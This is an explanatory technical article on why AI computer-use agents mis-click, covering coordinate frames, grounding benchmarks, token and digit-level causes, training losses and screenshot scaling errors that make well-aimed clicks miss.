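# Mis-clicks by AI models that operate user interfaces: causes, unintended submissions and safeguards

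## How does a vision-language model click on something?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. Since late 2024, several AI companies have offered vision-language models that can operate a computer. Software sends the model a screenshot, the model specifies a point on it, and the software clicks there. A model that repeatedly reads screenshots and issues clicks and keystrokes in this way is called a computer-use agent. Because these agents use the same buttons and menus as people, they can operate almost any program, but they can also press the wrong button. A mis-click is a click that lands outside the intended element. A mis-click on empty background may have no effect, but one on a button marked "Pay", "Send" or "Delete" can cost money or destroy a file, and the user may be unable to undo it.

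### One click from start to finish

The model never touches a mouse. It only writes text, and a separate program, which the developer runs, turns that text into mouse movements. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the company's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, uses the example of a user who asks for a picture of a cat on the desktop. One click in that task goes as follows:

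1. The program captures the whole screen as an image and sends it to the model together with the user's request.
2. The model reads the image and the request and writes a reply. The reply contains a sentence of explanation (it will open the web browser) and a structured command, `left_click` at [512, 742]. The first number counts pixels from the left edge of the screenshot and the second counts pixels from the top.
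3. The program moves the pointer to that point on the real screen and presses the left button.
4. The program reports back to the model. For a click, the word "OK" is enough. It means that the click took place, not that it hit anything useful.
5. The program captures a new screenshot, and from this the model works out what happened and what to do next.

The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting another action, or until it reaches a limit the developer has set. The model does not see the screen between screenshots. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, a post from October 2024, compares this view of the screen to a flipbook and notes that the model can miss a notification that appears only briefly. A model can also send several actions in one reply and may not see the screen between them.

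Other companies' agents use much the same loop. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide, the model clicks a search field at x = 405, y = 157 and then types "penguin". For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends a variant in which the model writes a short script and the program runs it, so a click becomes one line of code.

Google's *Computer use*, the equivalent guide for the Gemini models, describes a different coordinate frame, meaning the grid that a coordinate refers to. Claude's frame is the screenshot it received, which may be smaller than the real screen. Gemini places its point on a grid of 1000 by 1000, whatever the shape of the screen, and the program converts the result into pixels. On a screen 1440 pixels wide and 900 high, Gemini's point (450, 120) becomes pixel (648, 108). A program that treated 450 as a pixel count would click almost 200 pixels too far to the left.

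### Targets, distractors and accuracy

The model has the most trouble with the second step, turning a picture and a request into two numbers. GUI grounding means finding the place on a screenshot that an instruction refers to (GUI stands for graphical user interface, the windows, buttons and menus of ordinary software). The target is the element that the click should hit, and a distractor is any other element that the model clicks instead.

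*ConClick* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of where wrong clicks land, illustrates the problem with an invoice page that has two buttons, "Review details" and "Pay now". Suppose the buttons sit side by side. "Review details" spans 440 to 580 pixels across the screenshot and 724 to 760 pixels down. "Pay now" is the same size and starts after a 16-pixel gap, so it spans 596 to 736 pixels across. The instruction is to open the details, so "Review details" is the target.

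A click at (512, 742) is inside the target's box, because 512 lies between 440 and 580 and 742 lies between 724 and 760. A click at (588, 742) misses the box by 8 pixels and lands in the gap, where it probably does nothing. A click at (604, 742), 16 pixels further right, presses "Pay now".

Researchers usually score such clicks by click-point accuracy, the share that fall inside the target's box. *How Auxiliary Reasoning Unleashes GUI Grounding in VLMs* (2025) gives the formula:

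$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[(x_i, y_i) \in B_i\right]$$

Here *N* is the number of test clicks, (*x<sub>i</sub>*, *y<sub>i</sub>*) is the point the model chose in test *i*, and *B<sub>i</sub>* is the box around the target. The bracketed term equals 1 when the point is inside the box and 0 when it is not. The three clicks on the invoice page give an accuracy of one third. Every miss scores 0, however close it is to the box, so the click in the gap and the click on "Pay now" count as equally wrong. Zhang and colleagues object to this because only the click on "Pay now" can start a payment.

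### Actions that commit the user

Pressing "Pay now", unlike pressing "Review details", has an effect outside the agent's own session. A click or key press that submits, pays, sends, publishes or deletes is a committing action. This definition follows OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety report on an early computer-use agent, which distinguishes actions that "affect the state of the world", such as completing a purchase or sending an email. Some committing actions are easy to reverse. Others are irreversible, meaning that the user cannot undo their effect or can do so only with considerable trouble or expense. Sending an email to the wrong person is a common example.

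Key presses can also commit the user to an action. Google's typing command has an option to press Enter after the text, which runs a search in a search box but may place the order in a checkout form.

The command to click at (666, 742) is the same whether that spot holds a help link or the middle of a "Pay now" button. A program that carries out the model's commands therefore cannot identify which clicks commit the user to something unless it also checks what is under the pointer.

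### Three failures that look alike

Suppose a user asks an agent to check an invoice for errors and later finds that the agent has paid it. The log shows a click on "Pay now". At least three failures could have caused that click.

The model may have identified the right target but written the wrong coordinates. Its reasoning mentions "Review details", but its coordinates fall 24 pixels past the edge of that button. *Fara-1.5* (2026), a report on training computer-use agents, uses "grounding error" only for coordinates that miss a correctly identified target. *OSReward* (2026), which evaluates automatic judges of agents' work, classes inaccurate coordinates as "action errors", along with wrong keystrokes.

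The model may also have chosen the wrong element. For example, it might mistake "Pay now" for the button that leads to the details and click it accurately. Anthropic's troubleshooting advice attributes this kind of error to ambiguous instructions or similar-looking elements nearby. For clicks that land in the right area but just miss, the advice suggests that the target may be very small, or that the screenshot may have lost detail or changed shape when the program resized it.

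The last possibility is that the model clicks accurately but follows a wrong plan. The model concluded that dealing with an invoice means paying it, and it pressed "Pay now" deliberately. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents recover from their own errors, includes examples of agents picking records from the wrong year or creating events in the wrong calendar application.

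Wrong points and wrong elements both count as mis-clicks. Unwanted payments can also result from a wrong plan, which is not a mis-click and which better aim would not prevent. Anyone who counts every unwanted payment as a mis-click will therefore overestimate how much better aim could achieve.

The position of a click gives some evidence of which failure occurred. A click just inside "Pay now", on the side nearest another control, suggests that the model was aiming at that control and missed. A click in the centre suggests that the model meant to press "Pay now", but does not show why. To learn more, an investigator needs a record of what the model intended. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026), a study of agent failures, labels a failure a "grounding error" only if the model's reasoning shows that it had identified the correct target. Gemini's replies include an "intent" field that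 states what each click is for. Current Claude models leave their reasoning out of the reply unless the developer requests a summary.

Early accounts of mis-clicks often lack the detail needed to show what went wrong. While Anthropic's staff were filming demonstrations for the 2024 launch of computer use, Claude accidentally clicked to stop a long screen recording, and all the footage was lost. Anthropic's word "accidentally" suggests a mis-click, but it doesn't establish whether Claude aimed at something else and missed or mistook the stop control for another button.

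Classification schemes also differ in how they treat clicks on the wrong element. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) counts both wrong coordinates and wrong controls as grounding failures, whereas *Fara-1.5* and *OSReward* count an error as a grounding failure only if the model chose the right target. Two studies can therefore report different rates of "grounding error" for the same clicks.

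In long tasks, bad decisions appear to cause more failures than bad clicks. Hu and colleagues traced each of 619 failed runs by six agents to its earliest uncorrected mistake, and 57.3% of these mistakes were in planning or perception. The agents could also type commands into a terminal, so they had fewer occasions to mis-click than agents with only a mouse and keyboard. In two older collections of errors, execution errors such as invalid clicks dominated. But human demonstrators made those errors or researchers planted them, so they are a poor guide to the errors agents make on their own.

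### Two standard tests

*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests single clicks using 1,581 instructions, each with its own full-screen image, from 23 applications on three operating systems. Most of the software is professional, such as AutoCAD, Photoshop and MATLAB. People with at least five years' experience of each application captured the screens during their normal work, wrote the instructions and drew boxes around the targets. At least two annotators reviewed each item. The model receives one image and one instruction and outputs one point, which counts as correct if it falls inside the box.

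The targets fill 0.07% of the image on average, compared with 2.01% in the earlier ScreenSpot test. On a 1920 by 1080 pixel screen, that is a square about 38 pixels on a side. The newer test measures grounding separately from planning, since people have already decided what to click. It does not measure the consequences of a wrong click.

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 369 whole tasks in ordinary software such as a browser, an email program and a spreadsheet, all running in a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one). The agent looks at the screen, issues commands such as `click(300, 540)`, and looks again. At the end, a script checks the state of the machine, for instance whether the browser still holds Amazon's cookies. An agent can still pass after a mis-click if it repairs the damage, but it will fail if its plan is bad, even if every click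 is accurate. The result therefore mixes all three kinds of failure with the ability to recover from them. The virtual machine resets after each task, so a disastrous click does no lasting damage. A successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), lengthens the average task from under 30 agent steps to over 250.

### How models came to click

The first general models that could read images were poor at locating things in them. *The Dawn of LMMs* (2023), an early study of OpenAI's GPT-4V, asked the model for the coordinates of objects in photographs and found that it could locate them only roughly.

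A few months later, *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) showed how much this weakness mattered. GPT-4V described in words what to do next on a website, and its plans often worked when human annotators carried them out. The researchers then tried three ways for the system to find the element itself: matching a description of its text and type, choosing from a list of candidates, and choosing among labelled boxes drawn on the screenshot. All three did clearly worse than the human annotators. Specialised models were already closer. *SeeClick* (2024) describes one trained to locate interface elements, and most of its wrong points fell near the target.

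Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with computer use in public beta on 22 October 2024 (*Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku*, 2024). The software developer Simon Willison, who tried it the same day, wrote in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* (2024) that earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models could not reliably identify where to click on a screenshot, though Google's Gemini could already return boxes around objects. Anthropic described training Claude to count pixels accurately as "critical". The tool's first instructions also told the model to put the tip of the cursor in the centre of an element and avoid its edges.

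OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, a web agent first available to Pro subscribers in the United States. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the model behind it, which works in a loop of perception, reasoning and action. According to OpenAI's system card, the company first used examples to train the model to read screens and click accurately, then used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach it to reason and correct its errors.

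Two years after first releasing computer use, Anthropic still lists mistaken coordinates among the feature's known limitations. It tells developers not to give Claude tasks that need perfect precision unless a person is watching.

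## Why is an exact screen coordinate hard for a model to produce?

An ordinary automation script can read a button's position from a web page's code. A vision-language model has only the screenshot, and it must reduce about two million pixels to two short numbers. An image encoder, the part of the model that processes pictures, cuts the screenshot into small squares and turns them into lists of numbers. A language model then reads those lists along with the user's instruction and writes the coordinates as text, usually one digit at a time. The model can lose the exact position at any of these steps.

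Researchers have proposed a cause for each step. They have tested some of these causes by changing one part of a model or its training and measuring whether the clicks improved, but the others are supported only by a correlation across models or by an argument. Many of the experiments used models that are now several generations old.

### Patches and small targets

The encoder cuts the image into squares called patches. It turns each patch, or a small block of neighbouring patches, into a visual token, a vector (a list of numbers) that represents that part of the image. The language model works from these tokens and has no access to the pixels.

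In Qwen3-VL, a model family that Alibaba released in 2025, each patch is 16 pixels square, and the model merges every two-by-two block of patches into one visual token, so each token covers 32 by 32 pixels. A checkbox 16 pixels square takes up a quarter of that area, and the token also encodes whatever surrounds it, such as the first letter of its label. If the checkbox crosses a boundary between these areas, it is split among two or four tokens.

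Suppose a model could tell only which token contained the middle of the target, and always clicked the centre of that token. Token centres are 32 pixels apart in each direction, so the model would hit a randomly placed 16-pixel checkbox only 25% of the time. It would always hit a target 38 pixels square, which is about the ScreenSpot-Pro average. Real models can do better because a token's vector can also record where an edge or a symbol lies within its square, and this finer information matters much more for checkboxes than for ordinary buttons.

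These figures assume that the encoder receives the screenshot at full size. If software shrinks the image first, each token covers more of the real screen. Older models had far coarser tokens. LLaVA 1.5, an open research model from 2023, turns every image into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 visual tokens. If that grid is stretched over a 1920 by 1080 screen, each token covers a region 80 pixels wide and 45 high, 14 times the area of the checkbox.

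The most direct evidence that token size affects clicks comes from Microsoft's *Phi-Ground Tech Report* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which describes experiments that trained small models to output click coordinates and varied one design choice at a time. The models divide a large screenshot into crops and encode each crop separately, so a higher limit on the number of crops lets each token cover less of the screen. Raising the limit from 6 crops to 15 lifted accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 14.6% to 27.7%. On the desktop part of ScreenSpot-V2, an easier test with larger targets, accuracy rose only from 82.7% to 83.2%. This is what one would expect if coarse tokens mainly hurt clicks on small targets.

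But the benefit of using more crops soon levels off. Among the finished Phi-Ground models with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scores on ScreenSpot-Pro were 33.4% with 7 crops, 41.8% with 16 and 43.0% with 29. Going from 16 to 29 crops nearly doubled the time per click, from 313 to 603 milliseconds, but raised the score by only about one percentage point, so most of the remaining misses must have some other cause.

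Small targets are hard partly because they are rare in training data. Another Phi-Ground experiment gave the model many more tiny elements to train on by shrinking the screenshots and pasting them onto a white canvas. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 24.8% to 32.8%, with no change to the model's design. All of these experiments tested causes by intervention, but they date from 2025 and used models of modest size. A large model from 2026 may preserve more detail inside each token.

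### Keeping track of position

After the encoder produces the visual tokens, the language model still needs information about where each one belongs. Language models combine information through attention, which compares tokens with one another and sets how much each one draws on the rest. Attention alone ignores order, so without position information, shuffling the screenshot's tokens would not change the result.

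Position encoding gives the model information about token order. A common method, rotary position embedding, rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on each token's place in the sequence. The result of comparing two tokens then depends partly on how far apart they are in that sequence. LLaVA 1.5 lists its visual tokens row by row, like words on a page. The token directly below another therefore comes 24 places later, and the model has to learn that a gap of 24 means "one row down".

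Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, argue that this signal can be present and still have little effect. Their argument starts from the score that attention computes for a pair of tokens:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{\|q_i\|\,\|k_j\|\cos\phi}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here *q<sub>i</sub>* and *k<sub>j</sub>* are the two vectors that the model compares, *d* is the number of entries in each, and *φ* is the angle between them. The double bars denote a vector's length. Rotation changes the angle but not the lengths, so position can affect the score only through cos *φ*.

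Across 5,000 captioned images, text tokens in LLaVA 1.5 had norms between about 0.3 and 1, and visual tokens between 10 and 1,000. Vectors that long would dominate the text, so the model learns during training to scale down their attention scores. It then gives little attention to any visual token, and changing a token's position makes little difference to the output.

Qi and colleagues tested how much the model used the order of the visual tokens by shuffling them at random before the language model received them. Accuracy on four standard sets of questions about images fell by between 0.2 and 2.74 percentage points. The model could still correctly describe a picture whose tokens had been shuffled.

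This is weaker evidence than it appears. The encoder has its own position signal, so each visual token may carry a trace of its original location even after the shuffle. Many of the test questions also don't depend on location. When the model was retrained with a single visual token for the whole image, its performance fell by at most 8.5% on any reported test. No model could click accurately from one token, so questions that can be answered from one token are a poor test of clicking.

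A second, more informative experiment used 500 simple pictures of coloured shapes and 3,000 questions that require spatial knowledge, such as whether the circle is below the square. The researchers retrained LLaVA 1.5 by its original recipe but rescaled the visual token vectors to about the same length as the text token vectors. Accuracy rose from 56.6% to 59.3%. Questions about which colour was where improved most, from 79.6% to 88.0%, while questions about the relative position of two shapes became slightly worse. Another version also used features from the middle layers of the encoder, which keep more local detail than the final layer, and reached 64.8%. Some information about position therefore seems to be lost inside the encoder, before the language model can use it.

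Large norms thus appear to be a small part of the problem, at least in LLaVA 1.5. That model was already old when the paper appeared, and its task was answering questions in words. *GUI-PRIMITIVES* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) mentions the mechanism as a possible reason newer models misplace clicks, but does not test it.

Newer experiments support the broader idea that a model can hold information about position and fail to use it. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) reports experiments that changed the internal state of ten models at the word that names an object, then compared how strongly the change affected the answer under different prompts. The effect was positive in all ten models when the prompt told them to describe where they saw the object, but it disappeared or reversed in eight when the prompt told them to think step by step in words. So every model could use an encoded position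 in its answer, but whether it did depended on the wording of the prompt. The answers were verbal, so it is uncertain how far the finding applies to pixel coordinates.

Putting the instruction before or after the screenshot also affects click accuracy. Most language models process each token using only the tokens up to that point, so if the screenshot comes first, the instruction cannot influence how the model processes the image. In the Phi-Ground experiments, putting the instruction first raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 27.7% to 30.6% with the higher crop limit, and from 14.6% to 18.7% with the lower one.

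### Writing a position in digits

A model that has located the target must still write down the target's position. A language model produces text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. The Phi-Ground report by Zhang and colleagues notes that most language models split numbers into digits, so that 123 becomes "1", "2" and "3". At each step the model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and the software picks one.

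Suppose the correct horizontal coordinate is 512. A model that writes 513 or 612 gets one digit wrong either way, but 513 misses by one pixel, which will hardly ever matter, while 612 misses by 100 pixels and may press a different button.

Standard training uses a loss called cross-entropy. A loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are, and training adjusts the model to make it smaller. For the number 512, the cross-entropy is:

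$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\log p(5) - \log p(1 \mid 5) - \log p(2 \mid 5, 1)$$

The first term depends on the probability the model gave to "5" as the first digit, the second on the probability of "1" after a correct "5", and the third on the probability of "2" after a correct "51". The formula does not depend on how the remaining probability was divided among the wrong digits, or on how far the resulting number is from 512.

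Suppose the correct coordinate is 512. One model gives the correct last two digits a probability of 100%, but gives the hundreds digit a 60% chance of being 5 and a 40% chance of being 6. If the software picks digits according to these probabilities, it will click at 612 four times in ten. A second model gives the correct first two digits a probability of 100%, but gives the units digit a 60% chance of being 2 and a 40% chance of being 3, so the software will click at 513 equally often. Both models have a loss of −log 0.6, or about 0.51, but the first is off by 40 pixels on average and the second by 0.4.

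Numbers near a round hundred create the opposite problem. If the correct value is 500, 499 is only one pixel away, but all three digits are wrong. *BAMI* (2026), which proposes a way to correct errors in GUI grounding, describes the general problem as a mismatch between the text of a coordinate and distance on the screen.

The mismatch follows from the formula, so it holds for any model that writes digits and trains on this loss alone, including those of 2026. It may not cause many mis-clicks, because training on many examples can teach a model which digits to predict with high confidence, even though no single example indicates how far off a wrong digit would be.

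Two studies from 2026 found that models are less certain about coordinates than about the rest of their output. According to *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026), 71.5% of coordinate tokens on ScreenSpot-V2 had a probability below 0.6, while 78.1% of the other tokens had one above 0.9. Much of this uncertainty is harmless, because a click on a button 140 pixels wide, such as "Review details" on the invoice page, will succeed with almost any units digit. *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that among open models, uncertainty about the hundreds digit was the best single predictor of a miss, so it might serve as a warning signal. Both findings are correlations. A model may be unsure of the hundreds digit because it cannot tell which of two buttons is right, and a better way of writing numbers would not fix that.

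### Training losses that measure distance

If the loss ignores distance, the obvious remedy is to add distance to it. Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2024), in *Regress, Don’t Guess*, proposed a number token loss for language models in general. Their preferred version is:

$$L_{\text{NTL}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j} \hat{y}_i^{\,j}\,\lvert y_i - V_j\rvert$$

*N* is the number of text positions the loss averages over, and positions without a number contribute zero. At position *i*, *y<sub>i</sub>* is the correct digit, *V<sub>j</sub>* is the value of digit token *j*, and *ŷ<sub>i</sub><sup>j</sup>* is the probability the model gives that token. The loss multiplies each digit's probability by that digit's distance from the correct one and adds up the results. During training, the researchers added 0.3 times this loss to the usual cross-entropy.

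An alternative version compares the correct digit with the average of the model's predictions, so the loss can be zero even when the model is always wrong. For example, if the correct digit is 4 and the model gives a 50% chance each to 0 and 8, the average is 4. The version above avoids this by measuring each digit's distance from the correct digit separately.

On a large set of mathematics questions, the number token loss raised the accuracy of T5, an older language model, from 64% to 75%. But it ignores each digit's place in the number, which is a problem for coordinates. If the correct value is 512, the loss penalizes 912 more than 612, because 9 is further from 5 than 6 is. It penalizes 612 and 513 equally, though, because each has one digit that is off by one, so it gives the same score to the two models in the 512 example.

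*PanoGrounder* (2025), which locates objects in three-dimensional scenes, fills this gap by weighting each digit's distance by its place value, for example 100 for hundreds, 10 for tens and 1 for units. The table shows each loss applied to the two models.

| | Unsure of the hundreds digit | Unsure of the units digit |
|---|---|---|
| Possible outputs | 512 (60%), 612 (40%) | 512 (60%), 513 (40%) |
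| Average error | 40 pixels | 0.4 pixels |
| Cross-entropy | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Number token loss, summed over the three digits | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The same distances, weighted by place value | 40 | 0.4 |

With the weights, the distance loss equals the average error in pixels, but it still goes wrong near round numbers. If the correct value is 500 and the model gives the first digit a 40% chance of being 4 because it might write 499, the loss is 40, as if the model might click 100 pixels away instead of one.

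The Phi-Ground researchers tried similar ideas on actual clicks. One was digit smoothing, which gives partial credit to wrong digits according to how close they are. Ordinary training gives the correct digit a label of 1 and every other token a label of 0. Digit smoothing instead gives a wrong digit *K* the label

$$\tilde{y} = 1 - \frac{d(K,T)}{\psi}$$

where *T* is the correct digit, *d* is the distance between them and *ψ* controls how quickly the credit falls. Tokens that are not digits still get 0. In the setting that worked best with little data, *d* was the plain difference and *ψ* was 30, so a digit one away from the correct one received a label of 0.97.

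When the model was trained on 50,000 examples, this smoothing setting raised its accuracy on ScreenSpot-V2 from 52.3% to 60.1%. When it was trained on a million examples, with much larger batches, it scored 84.1% with smoothing and 84.2% without. On Microsoft's own set of 211 Windows tasks, smoothing raised the small run's score by 6.4 percentage points and lowered the large run's by 1.2, which the researchers regard as within normal fluctuation.

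Weighting the digits by place had much the same result. Reducing the weight of the tens and units digits helped slightly in small runs but gave no consistent benefit in large ones. When the researchers raised the digits' weights above those of ordinary text, the model began to write answers in formats the software could not read, and accuracy fell to nearly zero.

Zhang and colleagues suggest why large-scale training makes these corrections unnecessary. Small errors in the training data change the units digit from one example to the next but rarely affect the hundreds digit. Over many examples, the model therefore learns the hundreds digit more reliably, an effect similar to giving that digit a higher weight. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

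In one experiment, researchers replaced digits with 1,000 new tokens in the model's vocabulary, one for each possible coordinate value, so that a single token could stand for 512. The best of several versions scored 83.2% on the Windows tasks, compared with 88.9% for ordinary digits. Digits may have scored higher only because the model had used them throughout its earlier training and had never seen the new tokens. Other systems, such as GUI-Actor, select a region of the image instead of writing coordinates.

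The interventions therefore suggest that a loss that ignores distance slows learning, and that enough click data can largely make up for it. The researchers tested the distance-aware losses on ScreenSpot-V2 and the Windows tasks, but did not report results for the tiny targets of ScreenSpot-Pro, where an error in the tens digit can be enough to miss. *DEL* (2026) and *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) propose new distance-aware losses for numbers in general.

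### Describing an image and pointing at something in it

The remaining cause is how models learn about images. General-purpose models get most of their knowledge from pre-training, a long first phase in which they learn to predict text, including text that accompanies images. A caption such as "an invoice page with two buttons" is equally correct wherever the buttons are, so a model can become very good at predicting captions without learning to state the position of anything to within a few pixels. LLaVA 1.5's correct descriptions of shuffled images are consistent with this explanation.

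A small model trained on user interfaces can also click more accurately than much larger general models. The Phi-Ground report includes results on 557 clicks that people made while using a macOS desktop. GPT-4o, a large general model from OpenAI, hit the target in 5.2% of them, and a general version of Qwen2.5-VL with more than 70 billion parameters hit it in 24.8%. UI-TARS-2B, which has only 2 billion parameters but was trained on user interfaces, reached 59.8%. *MedSPOT* (Shakeel, Ali and colleagues, 2026), which tested 16 models on medical imaging software, also reports a substantial gap between general-purpose models and those that specialise in user interfaces.

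These are correlations, because the models also differ in design, age and how they handle large images. The training experiments in the Phi-Ground report come closer to isolating the effect of training on click examples. With the standard loss function, accuracy on ScreenSpot-V2 rose from 52.3% after 50,000 click examples to 84.2% after a million, although the researchers also increased the batch size. Adding a small share of Photoshop screenshots to both training phases raised accuracy on Photoshop clicks from 68.1% to 74.8%, while general accuracy stayed about the same.

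The choice of training examples matters as well as their number. Zhang and colleagues found that data from web pages contained almost no buttons on the right-hand side, where pages usually have a scroll bar. When they chose web examples with targets spread evenly across the screen, accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 31.5% to 33.1%. The gain is small, but it suggests that a model also learns where buttons usually are, which can mislead it in software with an unusual layout.

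These experiments show that practice in clicking helps, as one would expect if pre-training had left a gap. But none of them changed the pre-training, so they do not show how much of the gap comes from learning on captions.

### Counting and clicking in the same scene

If models learn to describe more easily than to point, the same model should be better at describing a scene than at acting on it. *ROSE* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests recent models for this difference.

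Each of the 1,512 scenes is a grid in which most cells contain the same picture and a few contain a slightly different one. The odd cells might hold a similar Chinese character, another company's version of the same emoji, or a piece of pixel art with a small edit. The instructions never say what the odd picture looks like, so the model must first work out what is normal for that grid. The researchers ask five separate questions about every scene:

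- how many odd cells the whole grid contains
- how many there are within certain rows or columns
- which cells to click within certain rows or columns
- which cells to click within a region marked on the image
- which cells to click outside a given region, and how many there are

In this test, a "click" is a row and column number. An answer passes only if it is exactly right, so a model that finds three of four odd cells fails. The test covered nine models, with step-by-step reasoning turned off where possible. One trained person, who could zoom in on the images, passed 98.8% of the items.

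Every model did worse at clicking than at counting. GLM-5V-Turbo averaged 60.5% on the two counting tasks and 16.0% on the three clicking tasks. Qwen3.6-Plus fell from 72.8% to 35.3%, Gemini-3.1-Pro from 93.4% to 70.0%, and GPT-5.5 only from 95.4% to 90.1%. Two Claude models also scored low, but nearly 40% of their answers broke the required format, so their scores are a weaker measure of vision.

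Part of the drop comes from the scoring. A count can still be right if the model overlooks one odd cell and wrongly includes another, but a clicking answer needs every cell to be right. A model that located each cell correctly 90% of the time would get all of three cells right only 73% of the time.

To separate the sources of error, Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models to click all the odd cells in the grid, without restricting them to a region.

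| Model | Count all odd cells | Click all odd cells | Click odd cells in a marked region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.3% | 67.1% | 37.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 92.8% | 86.5% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.8% | 91.8% | 84.3% |

The models scored 2 to 13 percentage points lower when they had to give positions instead of a count, and a further 7.5 to 29 points lower when they had to click only within a region. Deciding which cells the instruction covered was therefore a bigger problem than stating their positions. On the invoice page, this is closer to choosing the wrong button than to missing the right one by a few pixels.

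A further control used the same image and region for both questions and changed only the form of the answer, from a count to clicks. Qwen3.6-Plus clicked the right cells in 52.7% of the regions it had counted correctly. It did worst in regions where it had correctly counted zero odd cells, refraining from clicking in only 18.3% of them. GPT-5.5 responded correctly in 95.8% of the regions it had counted correctly, and in 93.6% of those with no odd cells.

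ROSE provides strong evidence that several 2026 models could report on a scene much better than they could act on it. Its evidence about the cause is weaker, because it varied the task but not the models' training. It also provides little evidence about the effects of patches or long coordinates, since a cell is a much coarser target than a pixel and its row and column need only a digit or two each. GPT-5.5's small drop shows that a general-purpose model can largely close the gap, but the test does not show whether more practice in clicking, a better image encoder or some other change made the difference.

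## How can a well-aimed click still land in the wrong place?

A model can choose the right element, write coordinates inside it, and still press something else. A program has to convert the model's coordinates from the screenshot to the real screen, and the click misses if the conversion is wrong or the screen changes before the click arrives. Tests such as ScreenSpot-Pro cannot detect these misses, because they compare the model's point with a fixed image and never carry out the click.

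### Shrinking the screenshot

Models accept images only up to a certain size, so software often shrinks a screenshot before sending it. If a program shrinks a 3840 by 2160 screenshot to 1280 by 720, each pixel of the smaller image covers a three-by-three block of screen pixels, and a checkbox 16 pixels wide shrinks to about 5.

To place the click, the program multiplies the model's coordinates by three, which also multiplies any error by three. If the model aims at the centre of the checkbox and is off by 3 pixels in the small image, the pointer lands 9 pixels from the centre on the real screen. The edge of the checkbox is 8 pixels from the centre, so the click misses. With a full-size screenshot, a 3-pixel error would still have landed the click inside the checkbox.

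Shrinking also removes detail the model needs to aim. In Qwen3-VL, one visual token covers 32 by 32 pixels of the image, so each token would now cover 96 by 96 pixels of the screen. The checkbox would fill less than 3% of that area.

Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026), a guide from May of that year, lists two limits that an image must meet. For the Claude 4.6 models, the longer side can have at most 1,568 pixels and the whole image at most 1.15 million. For Claude Opus 4.7, the limits are 2,576 pixels and 3.75 million. The largest image that fits a pixel budget *P* without distortion has height *h* and width *w*:

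$$h = \sqrt{P/a}, \qquad w = a\,h$$

Here *a* is the screen's width divided by its height. If *w* exceeds the limit for the longer side, the image must shrink further. A widescreen image for the 4.6 models can therefore be at most about 1429 by 804, so even an ordinary 1920 by 1080 screenshot is too large. The table applies these limits to the checkbox on the 3840 by 2160 screen.

| Image sent to the model | Checkbox width in the image | Size of a 3-pixel error on the screen | Click aimed at the centre |
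|---|---|---|---|
| 1280 by 720 | 5.3 pixels | 9.0 pixels | misses |
| 1429 by 804 (limit for Claude 4.6) | 6.0 pixels | 8.1 pixels | just misses |
| 2576 by 1449 (limit for Opus 4.7) | 10.7 pixels | 4.5 pixels | hits |

The table assumes that the model is off by 3 pixels at every image size, but a real model's error may vary with the size. Anthropic observed that accuracy falls as screenshots need more shrinking, but published no figures. It recommends starting with 1280 by 720 pixels for the 4.6 models and 1920 by 1080 for Opus 4.7. Zooming in before clicking, or enlarging the controls, can recover some of the lost precision.

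### Coordinates in the wrong frame

Scaling the coordinates back takes a line or two of code, but a developer can forget it. Suppose the invoice page from the first section fills a screen of 2560 by 1600 pixels, and the program shrinks the screenshot to 1280 by 800. The model clicks "Review details" at (512, 742) in the screenshot. The program should double both numbers and click at (1024, 1484). If it uses the original numbers, it clicks a spot that appears at (256, 371) in the screenshot, far above the button and to its left. The log still shows (512, 742), which looks correct because it matches the button's position in the saved screenshot.

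The error is close to zero near the top left corner of the screen and grows with distance from it. If the screen is *s* times as large as the screenshot in each direction, a click meant for horizontal position *x* in the screenshot lands (*s* − 1)*x* screen pixels too far to the left. The same formula gives the vertical error. A menu at the top left may therefore work while clicks on a button at the bottom right miss every time.

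On many Macs, the error goes the other way because high-density displays can produce screenshots with twice as many pixels in each direction as the grid that positions the pointer. To hit a button at (600, 300) in such a screenshot, a program must click at (300, 150). Without this conversion, it clicks twice as far from the top-left corner as it should, which is off the screen if the target is in the right or lower half of the display.

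Anthropic publishes sample code that rejects points outside the display, which would catch those last cases. It would not catch a program's failure to scale coordinates up from a small screenshot, because every point in the small image is also a valid point on the larger screen.

With earlier versions of Anthropic's tool, the developer declared the display size, but Anthropic's servers silently shrank any screenshot that exceeded the limits. The model then worked from a smaller image than the program assumed, so its coordinates didn't match the screen's. Anthropic called this mismatch the primary cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. For example, a target 1,344 pixels from the left of a 1920 by 1080 screen would appear at about 1,000 in the shrunken image. If the model answered 1,000 and the program used that as a screen position, the click would land 344 pixels too far left.

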